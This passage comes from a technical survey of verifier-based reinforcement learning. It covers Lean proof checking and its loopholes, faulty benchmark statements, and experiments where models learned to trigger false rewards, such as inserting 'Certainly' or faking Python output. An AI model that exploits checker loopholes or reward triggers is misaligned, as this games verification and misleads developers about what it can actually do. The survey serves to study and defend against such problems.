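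The result is puzzling because a random reward does not depend on the answer. The average policy gradient is therefore zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. A consistent improvement has to come from something else, and researchers have proposed three explanations.

GRPO clips probability ratios, which lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones, even if the rewards are random. Shao and colleagues suggested that this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasons by writing code, which helps it solve mathematics problems. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that unreliable rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although it almost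 never reasoned in code. This is evidence against reasoning in code as the general explanation, though clipping could still strengthen some other habit.

The model may have seen the test problems during pretraining (contamination), in which case almost any training might prompt it to recall the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a benchmark released after the model.

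Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Rewarding correct answers improved it steadily, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They also found that part of the original gain was related to formatting. The base model scored much lower when its prompt used a chat layout it had not been trained on, and training with random rewards mostly restored the score it could already get without that layout. Chaudhry's format reward, which ignored whether answers were right, had a similar effect on sampled answers.

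**Model strength.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so the training does less harm and is more likely to help. It reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. It also argues that the problems used for training do not appear in Qwen's listed sources, but this does not answer Wu and colleagues, whose evidence concerns the test problems.

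Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found results that neither contamination nor model strength fully explains. They worked with OLMo 2, whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. The test problems were newly generated school-style arithmetic, so the model could not have memorized them. At the end of the main pretraining stage, accuracy was 2.5%. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards added only 4.3. In a copy saved shortly afterwards, once the developers had switched to more selective training data, accuracy started at 13.5% and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

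To test the role of model strength, Mao and colleagues trained these two versions of OLMo 2 on exactly the same samples with the same random rewards, so both learned from the same number of wrongly rewarded answers. The later version still gained more. It improved by 13.7 points with one set of samples and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier version improved by 2.9 and 0.6. The effect of this training therefore depends on something about the model itself besides the quality of the answers it writes.

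The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics to learn from, so the successful runs must have drawn on something the model already had.

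Random rewards are unreliable even where they help. The average gain of 26.8 points came from eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions of OLMo 2 from the later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points for only three versions. Mao and colleagues' successes therefore don't contradict Wu and colleagues, who found no stable gain on clean arithmetic.

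Contamination remains a good explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it cannot explain the gains on new problems. Researchers still dispute how much clipping contributes. Mao and colleagues do not know what the model learned in the successful runs. It may have begun to combine skills it already had, or only found a more reliable way to write out its answers. They suggest measuring pass@k after random-reward training as a next step.

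## Proof assistants as checkers

A proof assistant checks every step of an argument. By contrast, an answer matcher compares only final answers, so a lucky guess can pass, and a test suite runs a program on only some of its possible inputs. Most of the systems in this section use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013.

### How Lean checks a proof

A user writes a statement in Lean's formal language, followed by a proof. This short theorem says that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

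```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement, which introduces two propositions, P and Q, and an assumption, h, that both are true (∧ means "and"). The claim, Q ∧ P, comes just before `:= by`, which opens the proof. The other lines are tactics, commands that build the proof piece by piece. `constructor` splits the goal into two, Q and P. The second half of the assumption, `h.right`, proves Q, and the first half, `h.left`, proves P. If the last two lines were swapped, Lean would report an error, because the first goal is Q and `h.left` proves P.

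Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs of their own, so Lean doesn't rely on them to be correct. They produce a complete proof object, here the pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as a value of that type. The kernel works out that the two parts of the pair have types Q and P, so the pair has type Q ∧ P, which is the proposition to be proved. A compiler does a similar check when it confirms that a function expecting a list receives one. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel contains only the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic.

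With this design, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof, because only the kernel has to be right. Other people can also write their own version of the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, written in Lean itself. It can verify all of mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original.

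Best-of-n selection needs a very low false-positive rate when correct answers are rare. With a sound kernel, a system can keep sampling until a sample passes, even if only one in a million proves the theorem.

Lean also reports where a proof fails and which goals remain, so a search can call it after every tactic. A valid step may still not lead to a complete proof. Lean is stricter than a human reader, and it rejects a proof that would satisfy a mathematician if the proof skips a step that Lean's automation can't fill in.

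### Unfinished proofs and added axioms

When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. Lean has three standard axioms. One makes two propositions equal if they imply each other, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets users treat equivalent objects as equal.

Lean users can add their own axioms. If a file contains the line `axiom h : P`, a proof of `P` that only cites `h` will pass. Unfinished proofs create the same problem. Users mark a gap with `sorry`, and Lean then adds the unproved statement as an axiom, which later proofs can cite. According to Lean's reference manual, the editor's check marks appear even when a theorem depends on an unfinished one. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows such gaps as `sorryAx`.

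Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* advertises a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, with no `sorry` but two added axioms. Mintpath describes both axioms as classical results with published proofs. Lean's acceptance of the proof would show only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as Mintpath wrote them. If either formal version is even slightly stronger than the published result, the proof may establish nothing about P and NP.

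A tactic called `native_decide` settles a claim by running compiled code, so the proof assumes that the whole compiler is correct, as well as the kernel. Known compiler bugs have made it possible to prove `False`, from which every other statement follows.

Lean's own software has had loopholes too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that let the tactic `apply?` report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal check. At least three published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open theorem-proving model, depended on it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but a model trained before the fix could have earned reward from it.

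The Lean community has since released a stricter checker called comparator, which permits only a conservative set of axioms and blocks tactics such as `native_decide`. Lean's manual recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that comparator leaves some risks uncovered, including bugs like the one in `apply?`.

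### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can avoid all these problems and still prove something other than what its author intended. The kernel has no access to the original problem in ordinary language, so it can't check whether the formal statement matches it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce a Lean proof, starts with whether the code is in a correctly formatted Lean repository and ends with whether the code proves what they claim.

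Some mismatches come from Lean's arithmetic. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so 2/0 and the real square root of −1 are both defined as 0. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is also 0. The identity (a − b) + b = a, which holds in ordinary arithmetic, is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, since the left side is 3 when a = 2 and b = 3.

A vacuous statement has assumptions that can never all be true, so any conclusion follows from them. In an early version of one problem in the benchmark CombiBench, the assumptions included that a sequence had no period shorter than N, but under the formal definition a shorter period was trivial to prove. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a solver could finish the proof by deriving the contradiction, without doing any combinatorics.

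Other formal statements are too weak. A problem may require a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, while the Lean version requires only the inequality. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124 in a database of Paul Erdős's open problems. The proof was possible because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until then.

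Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in 13 released versions of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They ran automatic checks on the 10,318 statements in these versions and got 4,833 findings. In 398 cases the fault was mechanically certain, such as a counterexample to the statement, contradictory assumptions or an added axiom. ProverBench accounted for 208 of the 398, mostly because its files contained axioms or placeholders.

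These counts can't be read as error rates, because the 13 versions overlap and most findings are only warnings, such as that a denominator might be zero. When a language model reviewed the ProverBench warnings in context, it dismissed 35% of them and kept every confirmed fault. Automatic checks also miss statements that are mathematically sound but mistranslate the problem. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the mismatches between the formal and original versions, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

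Expert judgment isn't always reliable either. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count the Lean version of one linear algebra exercise as faulty because it omits the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The theorem is true without that assumption, because the axiom of choice gives every subspace a complement, even in infinite dimensions.

Mistranslation can also cause errors in a checker that uses Lean to grade ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates each answer into a formal claim and then tries to prove the claim. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. These errors probably came from the translation, since a sound kernel would not produce so many.

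### Training AlphaProof

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, a system that learns to write Lean proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) described its methods in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in Nature. AlphaProof's design follows AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself.

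Reinforcement learning needs many problems, but people have formalized relatively few. A translator based on Google's Gemini model therefore turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. In testing, its first attempt was right 60% of the time.

That rate is good enough for training, though it would be poor for an exam. A mistranslated problem is usually still a precise mathematical question, and proving it still gives the model practice. If the mistranslation is false, AlphaProof can learn from proving its negation. Vacuous statements are less useful because the model earns its reward by finding a contradiction.

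**Search.** At each point in a proof, Lean lists the remaining goals. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how promising each resulting position is. Lean runs the tactics and returns either new goals or an error, and the search explores the more promising branches further. When several tactics are available, only one has to work, but when a tactic splits a goal in two, as `constructor` did above, the search has to prove both parts. The search succeeds when no goals remain.

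Each completed proof becomes training data. The network learns to propose the tactics that worked and to evaluate positions more accurately, then guides the next round of search. The loop resembles expert iteration on the board game Hex, with Lean's logic replacing the game's rules. Failed searches can't add false proofs to the data because Lean checks every proof.

**Training on the target problem.** On the hardest problems, even a long search may find no proof for the network to learn from. AlphaProof therefore generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases, simpler versions and generalizations, and runs the same reinforcement learning loop on them and the original. Proofs of the easier variants train the network on the relevant techniques, which can help it prove harder variants and eventually the original problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement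 learning.

Training on variants differs from best-of-n selection because the model changes while it works on a single question. If a model's pass rate on a theorem is one in a billion, even a thousand times more samples than the compute budget allows might not be enough. Training on variants is meant to raise the pass rate instead. It takes far more compute than an ordinary query, and the developers have to repeat it for each new target.

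AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth, and their combined score was at silver-medal level. Some solutions took up to three days of computation. Experts translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A proof of a mistranslated problem is acceptable in training but would have earned no points at the Olympiad.

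### Open provers and their scores

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover are open models that also write Lean proofs. AlphaProof runs each tactic through Lean as it searches, while these models usually write a whole proof before Lean checks it. Each attempt is then one sample with one pass-or-fail result, so the earlier formulas for pass@k and GRPO apply directly.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 combines reinforcement learning with subgoal decomposition, which breaks a theorem into smaller statements. A model first writes an outline with `sorry` in place of each missing proof, then tries to fill the gaps one at a time. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas (intermediate results), and the model proves each with probability 0.1. Trying to prove the whole theorem at once would take 100,000 attempts on average. If Lean checks the lemmas separately, each takes ten attempts on average, or 50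 in all. The gain depends on finding a good outline, because the model can waste any number of attempts on a false or useless lemma.

Goedel-Prover-V2 adds self-correction. When a proof fails, the model uses the details in Lean's error messages to revise it instead of starting again.

Developers often compare provers on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems that includes many from competitions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least five widely used versions of it, and many papers don't identify the version used. A difference of a few points between two papers' scores may therefore come from the problems rather than the models.

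Faulty statements can also raise or lower provers' scores. The researchers took 20 problems with proven faults from four datasets and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model and Kimina-Prover's 8-billion-parameter model solved none of the originals, which were impossible to prove, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In ProofNet, many faulty statements were too weak, and the provers' scores fell when the researchers used a repaired version. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out in an overall score, so a plausible total does not show that the individual problems are sound.

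In training, a statement that is impossible to prove mostly wastes computation, because every sample fails and GRPO learns only from differences in reward between samples. A statement that is too easy produces rewards, but for proofs that require less mathematics than the developers meant to teach.

### Research results of 2026

In AlphaProof, Lean guided the search and supplied the rewards. For most of the research results that AI systems produced in 2026, the published record shows only that a finished proof was checked. A Lean proof alone does not show whether Lean's verdicts were also used to train the model or to help it find the argument.

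In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Erdos90*, in a public repository by plby, contains a formal proof that the counterexample works. As documented, Lean was used here to check a counterexample that already existed. Scientific American reports that Lean was used the same way for OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite.

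OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 26, 2026. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and the result also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension. OpenAI's model found the proof on October 18 and the Lean version followed the next day, so Lean checked an argument that was already complete. OpenAI describes the manuscripts it released as "raw research data", which mathematicians still have to turn into understanding.

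OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) that day. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with at most three terms each. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments. Under ETH, no algorithm can solve every case in subexponential time, meaning time 2^f(n) where f(n)/n shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI's algorithm solves every case in subexponential time and also counts the solutions.

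The Lean theorem and the manuscript give different running times. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, compares the exponents, leaving out constant factors:

| Version | Exponent of 2 |
|---|---|
| Manuscript | n log log n / √(log n) |
| Lean theorem | n (log log n)² / √(log n) |

Both exponents, divided by n, tend to zero as n grows, so either version refutes ETH. Lean has checked the main conclusion but not the manuscript's sharper bound. The difference between the bounds also shows that the formal proof is not simply a transcription of the printed one.

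In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm with the manuscript's main bound is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The theorem overturns a basic assumption about hard problems, but it doesn't speed up any practical calculation, and a reader couldn't learn this from the kernel's check of the proof.

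Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic has formalized the result in Lean 4, but the paper's provenance statement does not mention Lean in its account of the discovery.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper's account of the formalization. AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models also compared it with the printed version. The kernel checks the steps of the proof, so no one has to trust the models about those. Copies of one model could still all misread a definition in the same way during the comparison, which the kernel does not check. A human reviewer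 can focus on the theorem and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the whole proof. For ETH, those definitions still have to correctly describe 3-SAT, the computing machine and its running time.

Reviewing formal statements becomes a bottleneck when results arrive in bulk. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, at a reported total compute cost of about $2,000, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In early October it released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count complete Lean certificates for 42% of them, or about 156. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. OpenAI warned that some of the results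 without formal proofs "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). It published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so for most there is little evidence about how the model worked or whether it used Lean along the way.

Valid theorems can also be irrelevant to the result they were meant to help prove. *ProofVMM* (2026), a method for auditing Lean projects, examined an AI agent's contribution to Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs. The kernel had accepted 21 of the agent's theorems, but none was a step toward the main result, which remained unproved. The agent had spent several turns on lemmas about a product of 1152² input vectors before it opened the project's specification and found that 1152 was the number of coefficients in an internal polynomial.

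## How checker errors change what a model learns

Lean's kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof. Answer matchers and test suites make many more mistakes, and in training each mistake rewards a wrong answer or penalizes a correct one. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but mistakes that a model can learn to trigger may stop learning or even destroy abilities the model already had.

### How random errors weaken the reward

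An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns the reward with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, the same two rates that set the ceiling on best-of-n selection. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

FPR + J × r, where J = TPR − FPR.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. (An earlier formula used J for the average reward.) Youden's index is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

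Suppose the tests for the second-largest-value task accept 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. At a pass rate of 0.25, the mean reward is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.375. Subtracting this baseline cancels the constant FPR and gives correct programs an average advantage of +0.525 and wrong ones −0.175. Both are 0.7 times the values a perfect checker would give, +0.75 and −0.25. Plain policy gradient would therefore need about 1.4 times as many steps to make the same progress.

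GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which the errors change. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ. Here the errors raise σ from 0.433 to 0.484, and the gap falls from 2.31 to 1.45, which is 63% of its clean value.

### Testing the predictions

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies over a whole training run. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and checker errors affect only how quickly this happens. If J is zero, accuracy drifts without a trend. If J is negative, training makes the model worse.

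The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with the test suite's verdicts flipped at random. Each setting had five GRPO runs of 1,410 steps, with groups of eight samples and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems with one sample per problem.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
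| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The gains were almost proportional to J. The clean runs gained 8.0 points, the runs at J = 0.7 gained 5.8, and the two settings at J = 0.3 gained 2.5 on average. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

The two settings at J = 0.3 also show that false positives can do more harm than false negatives when correct answers are rare. At a pass rate of 12.8%, if a checker accepts every correct program and 70% of wrong ones, only about 17% of the programs it accepts would be correct. A checker that rejects every wrong program and 70% of correct ones would accept fewer programs, but all of them would be correct.

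At this pass rate and with large groups, the formula J/σ gives a gap in advantage about 2.3 times as large with false negatives as with false positives. With groups of eight, it is only about 1.25 times as large, because most groups contain no accepted program and produce no update.

At a pass rate of 0.5 the two kinds of error do equal harm, and above it false negatives do more. Rad and colleagues cite their formulas for the end of training as support for the result in the table, but those formulas support the opposite conclusion. The remaining error shrinks as 1/t² over t steps if the checker has no false negatives, and only as 1/t if it has some. False positives are therefore a greater concern on hard problems than on easy ones.

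### When random errors do lasting damage

With a KL penalty, random errors can lower the final pass rate, however long training runs. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adds random errors to Mroueh's idealized analysis of GRPO. In the factor that multiplies the odds of success, the exponent becomes J/(βσ) instead of 1/(βσ), where β is the weight of the penalty. In the earlier example, with a reference pass rate of 0.25 and β = 1, the pass rate settled at about 0.81. With the J = 0.7 checker, it settles at about 0.58, because the weaker reward can't pull the policy as far from the reference model. With the much smaller penalties that developers normally use, both pass rates are close to 1.

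The way errors cluster also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. In some runs, they flipped the verdicts for a whole group of samples at once. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a flip rate of 20% the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. The final score stayed within one point of the clean runs at flip rates up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty; at 20%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

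Flipping each sample's verdict independently did more harm. At a rate of only 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and flipping individual test results lowered it to 0.854, with two runs of each kind. A likely reason is that independent flips create differences within groups where every program should get the same verdict. If all eight programs pass, flipping all eight verdicts leaves them equal, so GRPO makes no update. Independent flips at 10% make the verdicts differ in 57% of such groups, and if only one program is wrongly rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65.

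The theory also leaves out differences between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J is then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

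Many real errors are repeatable. A test suite that lacks a list with repeated values accepts the sort-and-take-second program every time, and more samples do not average the mistake away. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in an otherwise exact checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps, then tested them on 500 new problems:

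| Checker error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
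| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Rewarding "Certainly" produced a plateau. The models opened with the word and then did the arithmetic normally. Once nearly every sample contained the word, nearly every sample earned the same reward, which left the models nothing to learn from. Rewarding "python" changed how the models worked. They wrote what looked like a Python program and then made up its output, because they could not run it.

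J does not predict this collapse. These checkers accept every correct answer, so J is never negative, and it starts close to 1 if few samples contain the trigger word. The theory assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, but here they also depend on whether it contains the trigger word, and the false-positive rate rises towards 1 as the model learns to write that word.

To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo separately with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Two properties of the phrase, both measured before training, largely determined the outcome. One was how often the model already used it. The other was its conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would get from an accurate checker. It is positive if those answers are correct more often than the rest. Four of the phrases show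 the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

If the checker rewards a common phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers, training collapses. For example, one model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers fades as the model learns to answer correctly. Rewarded phrases that tend to appear in correct answers spread along with those answers and lead to a plateau, even if they are fairly rare at first.

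A low error rate at the start therefore doesn't guarantee safety. In another test, the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught the models to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

When the trigger "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it, and their accuracy was close to that of training without the false reward. This may be partly because a wrong answer with the trigger then earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the model earns by trying to solve the problem once it is right more than half the time.

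Repeatable false negatives did much less damage, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic, although later than usual. A model can avoid these rejections only if some correct answers still pass. If a checker rejects every answer to one type of question, the model can learn nothing from those questions.

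### Training on leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026), Zhang studied the errors of a test suite that developers use, whereas Egashira and colleagues introduced artificial errors. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and how to judge it before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. One arm used the original tests, about three per task, and the other replaced them with the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, the random seeds and the 400 training steps, and each arm had five runs. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both arms on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval+ tasks.

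Average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but this did not reflect greater ability. On the held-out tasks, the model trained on the extra tests was ahead by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap below 1.5 points, and the upper bound of 0.75 met that standard. The standard was generous, because neither set of tests produced a gain of more than three points over the starting model on either benchmark, and a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of that gain.

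Of the programs rewarded for passing the original tests, 2,821 failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all of them under written rules and found that 47.6% were wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected, and programs that failed on inputs the task did not allow. The share was 68.8% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

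False positives made up about the same share of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the run (14.5%) as in the last (15.2%). Zhang also sampled from the untrained models and found that they already produced most of the same wrong outputs. This fits the idealized account of GRPO, in which accepted answers keep their relative proportions.

Two other small models gave similar results. The audit in the table took 16 samples per task before training and measured how many of the passing programs failed the extra tests.

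| | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Share of false positives judged genuinely wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

Zhang reviewed the Llama programs least thoroughly, so the higher share does not show that Llama suffered more.

In a further preregistered test, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three runs per arm, and again found no growth. The evidence is good for DeepSeek but weak for Llama, where the test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time. All the models were very small, the tasks were short, and the longer runs reused the same 250 tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about large models working on long tasks, where there may be more ways to exploit a test suite.

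### Why some repeatable errors are harmless

The planted errors ruined training, while the MBPP errors barely affected it, although both were repeatable. The main difference is probably how widely each error applied. In the arithmetic experiment, one word earned the reward on every problem, so every problem reinforced using that word. A gap in the MBPP tests usually rewards a particular wrong program on one task. Writing that program doesn't help with other tasks, and most tasks had no measured gap, so the model kept getting useful feedback.

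Another experiment by Egashira and colleagues supports this explanation. They made the checker accept any answer within a certain length range. Length is harder for a model to control than a single word. In most cases, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and training was only delayed.

Wrong answer keys are also specific to individual questions, but they do more damage than the MBPP tests did. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training entirely on wrong answers left a model 8% to 10% worse on mathematics than training on clean data. On a task of turning questions into database queries, human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. Zhu and Kang explain that earlier work had found such data harmless because many of its supposedly wrong answers were correct. A correct program still earns its reward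 under leaky tests, but under a wrong key a correct answer earns nothing and an answer that repeats the mistake earns 1, so J is negative on that question.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their October 2026 survey that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

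### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know a checker's error rates, they can replace each reward with (reward − FPR)/J. For the checker with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted answer then earns 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. On average, a correct answer earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The correction also makes the rewards noisier, because dividing by a small J magnifies random fluctuations.

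In GRPO, this correction has to come after the rewards are normalized, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. If J is the same for every prompt, the correction only makes the updates larger, much like a higher learning rate. It can change what the model learns if error rates differ between prompts or if the objective also includes a KL penalty.

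El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that needs only the false-negative rate. It estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small language model. In a test with planted formatting errors, the score was 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gain was between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

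Such corrections assume that errors are random. The second method failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even when it had the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

### Rechecking rejections and auditing tests

A small language model can also recheck an answer matcher's rejections during training. Xu and colleagues trained one, *TinyV*, on 638,000 labeled examples of real and artificial rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it adds some false positives, and Xu and colleagues did not report how many. If the model being trained learned to trigger these false positives, it could lose more accuracy than it had gained.

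More accurate checkers do not always improve training much. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a language model that classifies answers far more accurately than the Math-Verify library. Using xVerify for the reward added only 0.8 points.

Developers can look for gaps in test suites before training starts. In Zhang's experiment, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives on the tasks flagged by such an audit, compared with 2.1% on the others. About half of all false positives came from 18 of the 250 test suites. Programs written during training also exposed problems in 74 tasks that the audit had passed. Better tests would make the training reward more accurate, but at this scale they would hardly have improved the model.

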